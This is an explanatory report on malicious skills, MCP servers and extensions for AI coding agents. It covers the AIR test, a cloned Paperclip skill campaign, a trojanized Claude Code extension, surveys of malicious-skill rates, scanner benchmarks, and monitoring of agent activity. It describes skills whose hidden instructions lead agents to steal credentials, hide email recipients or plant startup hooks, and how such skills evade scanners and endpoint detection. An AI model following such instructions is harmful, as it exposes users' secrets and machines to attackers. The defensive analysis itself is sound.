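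Some skill marketplaces have since added automatic checks. By mid-2026, skills.sh displayed the results of three scanners, and ClawHub had its own detector for malicious skills. It is less clear whether the sites that Song and colleagues tested have become stricter about MCP servers.

### The AIR test

The security company AIR showed how a skill can pass these checks and change afterwards. The test used a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and was aimed at people who don't write software (The Hacker News, 2026).

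AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. Stars apply to a whole repository, so the new skill appeared to have 36,000 too. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

For setup instructions, the skill sent the agent to a web page at an address that looked like Stitch's but belonged to AIR. At first, the address led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including products from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used the addresses to count the agents it had reached.

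AIR puts the total at about 26,000, some of them on company accounts. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace, so it had an interest in making existing ones look unsafe. The method is much better established, because Trail of Bits, another security company, had got skills past the scanners on skills.sh and ClawHub three weeks earlier. AIR itself disclosed the test, and Constantin (2026) reported it on 23 June in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*.

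A review covers only what exists at the time, so no scanner could have read a page that AIR hadn't written yet. But AIR's address was already a warning sign. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 23 April and displayed on skills.sh, passed the skill and described that address as the vendor's own. The genuine Stitch site is on a Google address, so checking who owned the other address could have exposed the skill before anything changed.

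The audit also noted that the skill led to outside downloads, but treated this as a normal part of setup, which it often is. A marketplace could have stopped AIR by refusing every skill that takes instructions from a page the skill's publisher can edit, but this rule would also exclude many legitimate skills that link to current documentation. Anthropic's documentation warns that such skills are risky because the linked content may change.

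### The cloned skills on skills.sh

A real attacker used a similar delay a few weeks later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied a family of skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and modified the copies to steal credentials.

On 2 July 2026, the attacker set up a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and copied the genuine project into it. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh with their text unchanged, and one already had 2,264 installs. The attacker added hostile code to the surrounding software on 6 July and changed the skills on 11 July. That day, the leading skill was eighth on the site's trending list, and six skills in the family had a total of 46,600 installs.

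The attacker put the hostile instructions in a separate setup guide that the agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The main skill files described ordinary tasks, so someone who read only those would find nothing wrong. Honest authors also split skills up this way, because an agent's context has limited space. Several skills referred the agent to another skill in the family, which then led to the guide.

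The guide presented the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version and warned against the genuine package. It also directed the agent to fetch a program with a common download utility, run it and then delete it. The program searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets in up to 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine, and sent the attacker whatever it found.

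Zenity Labs found the skills on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a test environment to see what they did. GitHub and Vercel, the company behind skills.sh, removed the repositories and listings within 12 hours of hearing about them. Copies already installed stayed on users' machines. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users have to delete these themselves.

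The same attacker had much less success on PyPI. A package with similar credential-stealing code appeared there on 13 July, and someone reported it in under two hours. Another appeared on 20 July and was discovered in less than an hour. The hostile skills were available for about three weeks. One attacker's experience doesn't show how the two sites compare in general, but the gap is very large. PyPI has had years to attract outside companies that scan new packages, and the packages contained the stealing code itself, while the skills only told agents where to get it.

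#### What the 1.7 million installs mean

By the time they were removed, the skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. This figure counts installs rather than people. Individual skills reached nearly 300,000 installs each, and six skills at about that level would produce the whole total. Someone who installed the full family may therefore account for six installs, or twelve if they set it up again on another machine.

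The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean, although those users could have received the hostile version later. An agent that already had a working copy of Paperclip may never have opened the setup guide. An attacker can also inflate an install count by installing a skill many times, though Zenity Labs reports no evidence of this.

Zenity Labs saw the program collect credentials on its own test machines but doesn't know how many people had theirs stolen. Unlike AIR's test, the campaign was a working attack and very likely had victims, but the install total is a poor basis for estimating how many.

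Zenity Labs' wider search found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved package names that were still empty. An empty package would pass almost any review, and TechRadar reports that attackers were holding these names for later use.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

For about 11 hours on 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed a hostile version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Users could hardly have spotted it, because it had the correct name and arrived as a normal update.

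The attacker didn't need a lookalike name or Anthropic's publishing account. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), the attack began at Fireworks AI, a company that ran AI models for Cursor:

1. Fireworks AI exposed an access key that Cursor had given it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions. Some of these records contained passwords or other credentials that nobody had removed.
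3. The credentials gave the attacker access to several online services that Cursor used.
4. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put the tampered extension in the marketplace's cache, the stored copies from which it serves downloads.

Agents collect secrets as they work. If a developer pastes a password into a session, or an agent reads one from a file, the password may end up in a log that several companies can read.

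Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a malicious extension that looked almost identical to the genuine one. The attacker had added code at the start of its main file, and this code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The user didn't have to open Claude Code or give it a task, and no model had to follow an instruction.

The added code first gathered information about the machine, such as its name, its public network address and the user's Git email address. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables (settings that programs often use to hold keys) that looked like credentials. From the names alone, the attacker could still tell which machines probably had access to cloud services and were worth investigating further.

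The code then tried to set up lasting access through SSH. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys the user's account accepts, and opened an outgoing connection through which the attacker could connect back. It also set itself to run again after a restart, using a startup file on Macs and a scheduled task on Windows. Developers and administrators use all of these functions legitimately, so an intruder would have had little need for custom remote-access software.

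Remote access probably failed on most machines. The planted key works only if the machine's SSH service is on, and turning it on usually requires administrator rights that the extension didn't have. A faulty check in the code also made the extension skip this step on many Macs. Calum Hall, the head of the security company Phorion, warned that the backdoor would work on any Mac where the user had already allowed remote logins or later did so.

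Phorion analysed the extension and at first named Open VSX as its source. It corrected this to Cursor's own marketplace the next day, according to menow.fr's *Claude Code*. The mistake was understandable, since Cursor relies on Open VSX for many of its extensions, but it might have led users of other editors to search their machines unnecessarily.

Cursor's *Security notice* reports that no more than 5,000 users were affected. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that Cursor removed the hostile version, shut the whole marketplace as a precaution and rebuilt it before reopening. Uninstalling the extension from the editor didn't remove the planted key or the startup files, which were stored elsewhere on the user's machine.

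## How many marketplace tools are malicious, and how well do scanners find them?

Surveys of large skill catalogues in 2026 confirmed 0.1% to 0.3% of skills as malicious. ClawHub had a far higher rate in early February, about 12% on one count. Some scanners catch over 90% of malicious skills in tests, but they also flag roughly a quarter to a third of popular harmless ones. At the rates the surveys found, nearly all of those scanners' alerts would be false. The surveys counted skills, so their rates may not hold for MCP servers.

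### Five counts of malicious skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, did the most to confirm their findings. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, which index skills hosted on GitHub. Using pattern matching, with help from a language model, they flagged 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran each flagged skill for up to a minute in an isolated container with fake keys and recorded what it did. Two of the researchers reviewed the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

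Koi audited ClawHub at the start of February and reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857. That same week, Snyk's report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a set of 3,984 drawn mainly from an archive of everything ClawHub had hosted.

Two later surveys were much larger. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven catalogues. It flagged 620, of which the researchers judged 400 malicious. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of those, 82 posed as useful tools and the other 49 made their purpose obvious, sometimes in the skill's title.

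| Study | Date | Marketplaces | Confirmed malicious | Share | How they confirmed it | What counted as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Ran the skills, then reviewed them | Harmful behaviour with signs of intent |
| Koi | February 2026 | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | Koi's own audit | Koi's own judgement |
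| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 2026 | Mainly ClawHub | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Read some of the flagged skills | Malware, data theft and similar harm |
| Wang and colleagues | March 2026 | Seven, including ClawHub and skills.sh | 400 of 150,108 | 0.27% | Read all the flagged skills | Malicious behaviour, in the reviewers' judgement |
| Etteib and colleagues | June 2026 | LobeHub, ClawHub, skills.sh | 131 of 134,934 | 0.10% | Read the flagged skills | Harm to the user, the machine or the agent's intended work |

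Counting only the 82 disguised skills would lower the last rate to 0.06%.

### Why the rates differ so much

Koi and Snyk studied the same marketplace within days of each other, yet Koi's rate is six times Snyk's. One likely reason is that Snyk's team ran out of time to review everything its scanner flagged. The scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, but Snyk's 76 includes only skills that someone had checked. Koi's 341 falls between 76 and 534, so the two studies' findings about the site may be consistent.

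The malicious share also depends on when it was measured. ClawHub was small in early February, when attackers were uploading hostile skills in bulk. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March estimate from Cisco that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. Those figures imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, close to its size in Snyk's February data. By March, ClawHub had more than 30,000 skills, and the same 800 would have been under 3% of them.

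Later counts on ClawHub are much lower. MalSkills led to 230 confirmed cases among 37,858 skills (0.6%), and Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 among 30,228 (0.16%). The methods differ too much for these numbers to show a trend. Still, the rate should fall when a marketplace grows roughly tenfold and its operator removes known campaigns, even if attackers keep publishing.

Duplicates can inflate a count several times over. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 reported malicious skills from ClawHub's archive and found that only 100 were distinct. Snyk counted a copy separately if it had a new name or author. Copies matter for estimating the risk of browsing a marketplace, because each one is another listing that a user might install. They matter much less for estimating how many attackers there are or how many kinds of attack a scanner must recognise.

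#### What running a skill can miss

Requiring a skill to misbehave in a test makes each confirmed case more convincing but misses skills that misbehave only later or under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and classed 1.9% as missed attacks. This suggests about 78 more malicious skills among the 4,130 and a total rate of 0.24%.

Another 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that hadn't activated within the minute. The paper doesn't establish how many of these would do harm if they activated. If they all would, the total would be about 4,000 skills, or 4% of the collection. That seems unlikely, because conditional code is common in legitimate software, but the true share could still be well above 0.16%.

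The method may also work less well for other people. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 malicious skills, and when they ran the published version of the detection pipeline on those 57, it detected six. The skills or the pipeline may have changed in the meantime. Liu's team points out that the registries eventually removed all 157, but this is weak confirmation, because a registry has little reason to keep a free skill after a security researcher has called it malicious.

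#### What readers disagree about

Reviewers can catch a malicious skill by reading it, even if it never misbehaves in a test, but they often disagree. Etteib and colleagues had two reviewers read 359 flagged skills. They found 131 malicious skills, 27 clear false alarms, and 80 security-testing tools, which are built for attacks but not against the person who installs them. The other 121 remained in dispute.

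The paper reports a precision (the share of a scanner's flags that are correct) of 83%, excluding disputed cases and security tools. Over all 359 flags, precision would be 36% if none of the disputed skills were malicious and 70% if they all were. Counting them all as malicious would also raise the share of marketplace skills that are malicious from 0.10% to 0.19%.

Together, the surveys suggest that at most a few skills per thousand in large catalogues are confirmed malicious. The true rate is probably higher, because every method missed some malicious skills. Koi's 12% is also believable as the rate in one young marketplace during an attack.

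### A few accounts publish most of them

One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%) that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. Each impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines, including a promise that the user's credentials would never leave the machine. The skills also installed code from the attacker's server. Without this actor, the survey's rate of malicious skills would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

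In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, 81% of which were published by two accounts. In 86.3% of the skills, the harmful part was another program falsely presented as a prerequisite. About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency.

The concentration in two accounts partly reflects how the researchers searched. They started from skills that security companies had already reported, then looked for others by the same accounts. This method would find nearly all of a large, known campaign but few attackers who publish one skill and avoid attention. The figures describe known attacks well, but they probably overstate how much of the problem comes from the two accounts.

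Most of the 703 skills also delivered conventional malware, so they didn't rely only on programs already on the machine. By contrast, Wang and colleagues classed 359 of the 400 skills found by MalSkills as data theft, which an agent can often carry out with the utilities it already has. The two sets of skills were categorized differently, and some of the data-theft skills may also install malware. But the difference suggests that known campaigns are a poor guide to what remains undiscovered.

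Only 12 of the 703 targeted the agent itself, for example its goals or the order in which it obeys instructions. One skill, project-init, added a startup hook to Claude Code's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user didn't call the skill again.

This appears to conflict with Snyk's finding that 91% of its 76 confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection, probably because the two studies defined the term differently. An instruction to install a fake prerequisite deceives the agent, so Snyk may well have counted it as prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues classed such skills by the malware they delivered. Claims about how common prompt injection is in real attacks therefore call for caution.

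### Vulnerable is much more common than malicious

A vulnerable tool is one that an attacker can exploit even though its author meant no harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch outside content that could contain hostile instructions, and that 7.1% handle credentials unsafely. They found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but 9% of those skills fetched outside content.

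Of the 3,984 skills Snyk scanned, 1,467 (36.8%) had some kind of security issue. Wang and colleagues cite this number as "1,467 malicious payloads", which is nearly 20 times the number Snyk confirmed as malicious. The two figures are easy to confuse because they come from the same short report, and confusing them can make a marketplace look far more dangerous than it is.

For MCP servers, the closest comparable figures come from Zhao and colleagues and from Noma, and both are roughly one in four. These figures measure what servers could be used for, not how many have hostile authors.

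### How scanners work

Wang and colleagues describe a skill that offers to diagnose remote-login problems but steals the user's cloud credentials. Its instructions have the agent prepare a "diagnostic bundle", a configuration file adds the credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads the result to a server. They use this example to show why scanning is hard, since no single file reveals the whole theft.

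#### Fixed patterns

A pattern scanner searches for known signs of malicious code, such as instructions to read a credentials file. It takes well under a second per skill, and a false explanation of what the code is for doesn't change the result. In the example, it might flag both the access to credentials and the upload but not connect them. A legitimate backup tool could trigger the same two rules.

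Pattern matching works poorly when the attack is written in ordinary prose. Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the harmful elements in their 157 skills were in the main instruction file and only 8.5% were in code. One email skill contained instructions for the agent to add a hidden recipient to every message without telling the user.

Living-off-the-land techniques are also hard for scanners to distinguish from normal installation, because legitimate installers download and run programs too. Many of the skills that MalSkills wrongly flagged had installation steps that did this.

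VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, also depends on recognisable signs, so it works best on known malware.

#### A model as judge

A language model can read all the files together and assess whether a login diagnosis requires the user's cloud credentials. This is closer to the judgement a human reviewer would make. But the model may misclassify a malicious skill because of its cover story or other text written to mislead the model. Legitimate skills also install programs and ask for access tokens, so a model that readily flags such behaviour raises many false alarms.

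Malicious instructions are harder to find in a long skill. In one case reported by Liu and colleagues, an attacker copied a legitimate 484-line presentation skill and added three lines that made the agent upload the user's file. The rest of the text was almost identical to the original.

#### Running the skill

A scanner can also run the skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials and check whether the skill sends them elsewhere. If it does, that is strong evidence that the skill is malicious. But the test shows only what happened during that run, and a malicious skill may not act until after the test ends, or may do nothing harmful if it detects the test environment.

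### Three attempts to combine the methods

MalSkills first lists the sensitive operations in each file, such as reading a credential or sending data. It then traces how data moves between them, which shows that the credentials from the configuration file end up in the upload. A model makes the final judgement. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues removed the model's judgement, the false alarm rate rose to 49%. Removing the fixed rules from the same stage did not change the scores, so the model was almost entirely responsible for separating harmful from harmless uses.

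Locate-and-Judge, a detector by Etteib and colleagues, is designed to save money. A small model reads the whole skill, and the detector measures the model's attention, which is the weight it gives each piece of text while processing the rest. The idea is that an instruction has to attract attention before an agent will follow it. A stronger model then judges only the five passages with the most attention. Scanning all 134,934 skills this way cost an estimated $34, compared with about $76 if the stronger model read everything.

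The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain. In the laboratory test, the stronger model caught 10 of 21 malicious skills without the attention step and 11 with it. In the marketplaces, Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 confirmed cases, while full reading found 81. The 131 include only cases that at least one of the two methods found, so these figures don't show how many malicious skills both missed.

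SkillLite is meant for organisations that don't want to send private code to an outside AI company, so it uses a model small enough to run on local machines. Fixed rules collect suspicious behaviour, and the model works out what the skill is for and which abilities that purpose would require. It then judges whether the behaviour fits. In one of the tests by Ou and colleagues, removing the step that works out the purpose cut recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner catches, from 96% to 29%. This suggests that small models need help to see why an operation is out of place.

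### How well scanners do in tests

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They had generated 3,214 of the malicious skills with a language model and run each one to check that the attack worked or at least that an agent recognised it. Most of the rest were the 703 real samples. These are five of the results:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, real samples only | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
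|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99.5% | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2% | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6% | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a model | 80.5% | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |

VirusTotal's recall depends almost entirely on the type of attack. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials. Most of the real samples deliver malware, so VirusTotal's overall recall is high on them but low on the wider set.

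Guo and colleagues conclude that scanners rank in almost the opposite order on the two sets. That is true of VirusTotal but too strong as a general claim. Sentry's scanner had the best recall on the full set, and their results for each type of attack imply that it also caught at least 648 of the 703 real samples, which puts it near the top on those too.

The false-alarm figures also need care because the harmless skills were the most-downloaded ones on ClawHub, all of which had passed the site's security screening. According to Wang and colleagues, that screening uses VirusTotal. Skills that VirusTotal flagged would therefore have been less likely to enter the harmless set, which may partly explain why it flagged only four of the 4,000.

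Ou and colleagues tested scanners on a different set of real attacks, the 157 skills from the January survey, along with 299 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWard | 91.7% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, patterns only | 45.8% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, patterns only | 37.9% | 15.9% | 13.7% |
| SkillLite | 89.2% | 73.7% | 4.8% |
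| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 61.8% | 81.5% | 26.4% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 73.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% |
| Skill Vetter | 66.4% | 89.2% | 23.8% |

SkillWard caught 60.7% of the malicious skills in the mostly generated *MalSkillBench* set but only 7.1% in a collection of real samples. VirusTotal did better on real samples. The scanners' results moved in opposite directions because the two collections of real samples contain very different attacks, so a scanner's score on "real malware" means little unless the vendor explains where the samples came from.

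The measured recall of Cisco's scanner ranges from 7.2% with patterns only to 98.2% with a model, depending on the test. Etteib and colleagues report 15.4%, but they used skills that their own methods had flagged, which favours Locate-and-Judge in the comparison. Someone who installs the scanner and leaves the model off gets much weaker detection.

No scanner in either table both catches most attacks of every kind and rarely flags harmless skills. SkillLite comes closest on the second set, but it misses about a quarter of the attacks, and its developers ran the comparison. They also gave most of the competing scanners the same small model, which may have worsened some of their results.

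### What rarity does to a scanner's alerts

A third to a half of the skills in these tests are malicious, compared with perhaps two in a thousand in a marketplace. A scanner's recall and false-positive rate may be the same in both settings, but its precision can't be, because precision depends on the proportion of skills that are malicious.

In a hypothetical marketplace of 100,000 skills, 200 (0.2%) are malicious. A scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

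- It finds 0.95 × 200 = 190 malicious skills and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 0.02 × 99,800 = 1,996 harmless skills.
- It raises 190 + 1,996 = 2,186 alerts, of which 190 ÷ 2,186, or about 9%, are right.

This hypothetical scanner is better than any in the two tables. With the recall and false-positive rate that Sentry's scanner had on the full benchmark, scanning the same marketplace would produce about 197 correct alerts and 23,400 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts would be correct. With VirusTotal's rates, there would be about 43 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so around 30% would be correct, but 157 malicious skills would go undetected.

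With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the imaginary scanner would give very different results on ClawHub in early February. If 12,000 of 100,000 skills (12%) were malicious, it would find 11,400 of them and raise 1,760 false alarms, so about 87% of its alerts would be right.

Reviewing 2,186 alerts at ten minutes each would take one person about 364 hours, or nine working weeks. The 121 disputed cases in the attention study suggest that ten minutes wouldn't always be enough. A marketplace could instead block every skill the scanner flags, but it would then reject about ten harmless skills for every malicious one.

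Scanners can do better in practice than this calculation suggests. When Wang and colleagues ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills, 65% of its alerts were right. The 5% false-positive rate from their laboratory test would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, but the scan produced 220. The laboratory rate may have been higher because the harmless half of the test consisted of popular skills, which may do more complicated things than the average listing and so look more suspicious. The scan may also have required stronger evidence to flag a skill, in which case it probably missed more than the 8% of malicious skills it missed in the laboratory.

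Requiring two methods to agree also reduces false alarms. Of the 133 skills that both the attention method and full reading flagged in Etteib and colleagues' study, only three were clear false alarms. But the two methods agreed on just 59 of the 131 malicious skills, so a marketplace that removed only the skills that both flagged would have left the other 72 in place.

### The chance of installing a malicious skill

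If someone installs 20 skills, chosen at random and independently, from a marketplace where 0.2% are malicious, the chance that all 20 are harmless is 0.998²⁰, or about 96.1%. The chance that at least one is malicious is therefore about 3.9%. At ClawHub's rate in early February, that chance would be about 92%.

A user's risk depends on which skills they choose. Many users choose popular skills, which may protect them, since Snyk found no critical issues in the top 100 on skills.sh. But the July campaign on skills.sh showed that hostile skills can become popular too, and attackers also reach people searching for a well-known service by impersonating its brand. Someone looking for cryptocurrency tools probably faces a higher risk than someone looking for a spelling checker, because many known attacks target wallets.

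A user's choices of skills aren't independent either. People often install several skills from one publisher, so a victim may get several malicious skills at once while most users get none. For the same average number of malicious skills per person, this clustering means fewer victims, each with more of them installed.

The surveys give a skill with no users the same weight as one with 100,000. A better measure of risk would be the share of installs that are malicious, excluding automated ones. One successful campaign could raise that share sharply while barely changing the share of malicious listings.

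## Can defenders tell an agent's work from an intruder's?

Defenders can often tell that an agent ran a command, but process records alone rarely show whether the agent was working for its user or for an attacker. The agent's own logs can link the command to the user's request. In Claude Code, though, someone has to turn those logs on, and they don't record anything a hostile server's code does by itself.

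### How endpoint detection judges a command

Suppose PowerShell starts on an accountant's laptop and downloads a file. PowerShell is a signed Microsoft program, so its name alone means little. But endpoint software can also detect that its arguments (the text that tells it what to do) contain an unfamiliar web address, that Word started it, that the command ran seconds after the accountant opened an email attachment, and that she has never used PowerShell before. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they are good grounds for blocking the download.

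CISA recommends this kind of reasoning, including baselines for which programs normally start which others, and in what order. Most of these signals weaken when the parent is a programming agent:

| Evidence | What looks suspicious without an agent | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program | An obscure or renamed utility | Agents use obscure utilities too, but a renamed one is still suspicious |
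| Arguments | Disguised text or a strange address | Agents write oddly formatted commands, but a strange address is still suspicious |
| Parent process | A word processor starts a shell | Starting shells is an agent's normal work |
| Timing and order | Rapid commands, with a new method after each failure | Agents work quickly and retry |
| The user's normal pattern | Someone who never uses a shell starts one | The agent uses a shell on that person's behalf |

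The last row matters for people who don't program. CISA gives the example of an ordinary business user who never opens a command prompt. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, but a marketer whose agent builds web pages may now start shells all day without knowing it.

The result of a command is a more durable signal, because reading stored passwords, adding a program to the startup list or sending files to an unknown address is risky no matter which program does it.

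Judging commands by their text alone can also fail badly. In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,049 Windows commands, about 94% of them harmless, and used most of them to train detectors. Two standard text classifiers were about 99% accurate on commands held back from the same collection, but that figure is misleading because a detector that called every command harmless would have scored about 94%. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 50 commands used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, mixed with 50 harmless commands that used the same utilities. The two classifiers caught only 50% and 58% of the malicious commands.

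The researchers' own detector also reads commands character by character and uses earlier commands from the same session. It caught 94% of the Volt Typhoon commands but wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The test had only 50 commands of each kind, so both rates are imprecise. A separate part of the system flags unusual commands for review, including about 5% of harmless ones. If 100 developers each had an agent that ran 200 harmless commands a day, the system would raise about 1,000 false flags a day. Shoeb and colleagues leave process context to future work.

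### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis ask the narrower question of whether endpoint software can recognise an agent at all. They divide the evidence about a program into behaviour and identity. Behaviour includes the process tree (the record of which processes started which others) and the number and timing of network connections. Identity includes product names, publishers and the names of the remote services the program contacts.

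Two programs are behavioural twins if they behave identically but have different identities. For example, one script might contact a language model every few seconds and send commands to a shell. Its twin does the same but contacts an ordinary web service, such as a package registry. A detector that considers only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other script.

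Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this is trivially true. How much it matters in practice depends on how many ordinary programs are nearly twins, and a programmer's machine has plenty. For example, `npm install` downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their setup scripts through a shell.

A detector might still separate most real agents from ordinary scripts by measuring finer patterns in their behaviour. For example, models usually send their answers in small pieces, and an agent may run a command just after an answer ends. Canale and Soulis didn't test such a detector.

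#### The experiment

The test consisted of five runs of the same 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads on one Windows laptop. Most of the synthetic agents contacted real model services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands in a shell, so no model was making decisions. The AI components included an MCP server running without an agent. Three of the harmless workloads exactly matched agents in the test, five were ordinary developer jobs, and one was a script that had inherited an AI-related setting.

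One behavioural rule flagged any language runtime, such as Python or Node.js, that held an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. A second rule applied the same test to every program. The researchers' own program, Agent Detector, looks for processes connected to known model services and then checks whether they have started a shell. It also uses other evidence, such as configuration files. These are the results in the majority of runs:

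| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for language runtimes | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for all programs | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. On the same laptop, which a researcher uses for work, the broader rule also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

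Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, as Canale and Soulis warn. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs. When they repeated the experiment with administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time. They had also fixed the program after earlier versions failed on five of the cases, so those five were no longer fair tests.

The samples are also small. A detector that found all 12 agents could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, and one that raised no false alarms in nine cases could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about a third. Repeating the same cases five times does little to narrow those ranges, because it adds no new kinds of program. Canale and Soulis therefore don't use the results to rank detectors. The firmest result is that the behavioural rules fail on twins, since this follows from the definition.

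Agent Detector can miss agents that reach a model through a service it doesn't recognise, that finish between scans, or that run inside a virtual machine. It normally scans once an hour, but in the experiment it scanned within seconds of each agent starting. In a separate trial, 15 of 40 scans detected an agent that connected only intermittently.

#### Recognising a hijacked agent

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector to find unapproved agents. Hijacked agents are harder to find because an agent following a hostile skill is the same program, uses the same model service and starts the same shells as one following its user's instructions. Checking an agent's identity as well as its behaviour therefore doesn't distinguish the two.

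If the skill sends data to an unfamiliar address, that address may reveal the attack. But if the data goes to a service the user also uses, such as a code-hosting site, the process and network records of the two agents could be nearly identical. The clearest difference would then be in the text each agent had read.

### The Mac that Elastic investigated

Elastic's investigation of a developer's Mac in July 2026 shows how far process records can take an analyst. Two searches led to the machine on 23 July. One started from a web address with a bad reputation that a process under a coding agent had contacted. The other started from a group of alerts, including one about an agent installing something that would survive a restart. Elastic then reconstructed the preceding days:

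- On 20 July, its software flagged VPN and tunnelling programs as malicious. A tunnel can make a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. Elastic notes that commercial VPN programs often set off such alerts.
- On 21 July, a Python script requested data from an analytics service. A general-purpose utility also wrote to a file in which Claude Code keeps notes for later sessions.
- On 22 July, the number of processes started by AI tools rose sharply.
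- On 23 July, a Claude Code session with options that reduced the number of permission prompts opened a tunnel, logged in to a web application through a tunnel address and installed background jobs.

The process tree ran from Claude Code to zsh, the standard Mac shell, and from there to the utilities. It showed the order of events and many of the command arguments, including a username and password. One script kept trying a login page until it responded, then signed in and requested a spending summary. A background job checked every minute that the tunnel still worked. Malware often contacts its operator's server in a similar loop, but developers also write such loops to wait for an application to start.

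The records didn't include the tunnel program's arguments, so Elastic had to infer them from how people normally use it. The records also couldn't show what the user had asked for, whether Claude Code had read a hostile skill or web page, or whether the person behind the login was entitled to use that account. Many honest developers speak Russian, so the Russian word in the script's status messages is weak evidence of a foreign attacker.

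Other records could probably have shown whether an intruder or a developer was at work:

- The user's prompts would show whether anyone had asked for remote access to the application.
- A record of the files, skills and web pages that Claude Code had read would show whether the idea could have come from one of them.
- The application's login records would show which accounts people used, and perhaps where they connected from.
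- The laptop's owner could confirm or deny having set up the tunnel.

The prompts would be the most informative of these, but not conclusive, because an intruder who controls a machine can type prompts too, and a user's honest request can lead to a dangerous action if a hostile skill supplies the method.

### What the agent's own logs add

Claude Code can export records of its activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software. An organisation has to enable the export, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*.

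Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes similar logs for Cowork, a mode of Claude Desktop for general computer work. They record whether the user approved each tool action, rejected it, or had already given permissions that let it start automatically. They also record the permission mode and, for some actions, the result of an automatic check. All events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an analyst can start from a suspicious command, find the prompt that led to it and list everything else the agent did in response to that prompt.

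Records like these might have shown within minutes whether the Mac's user had asked for a tunnel. An approval is weaker evidence of what the user wanted, because people often stop reading permission requests closely.

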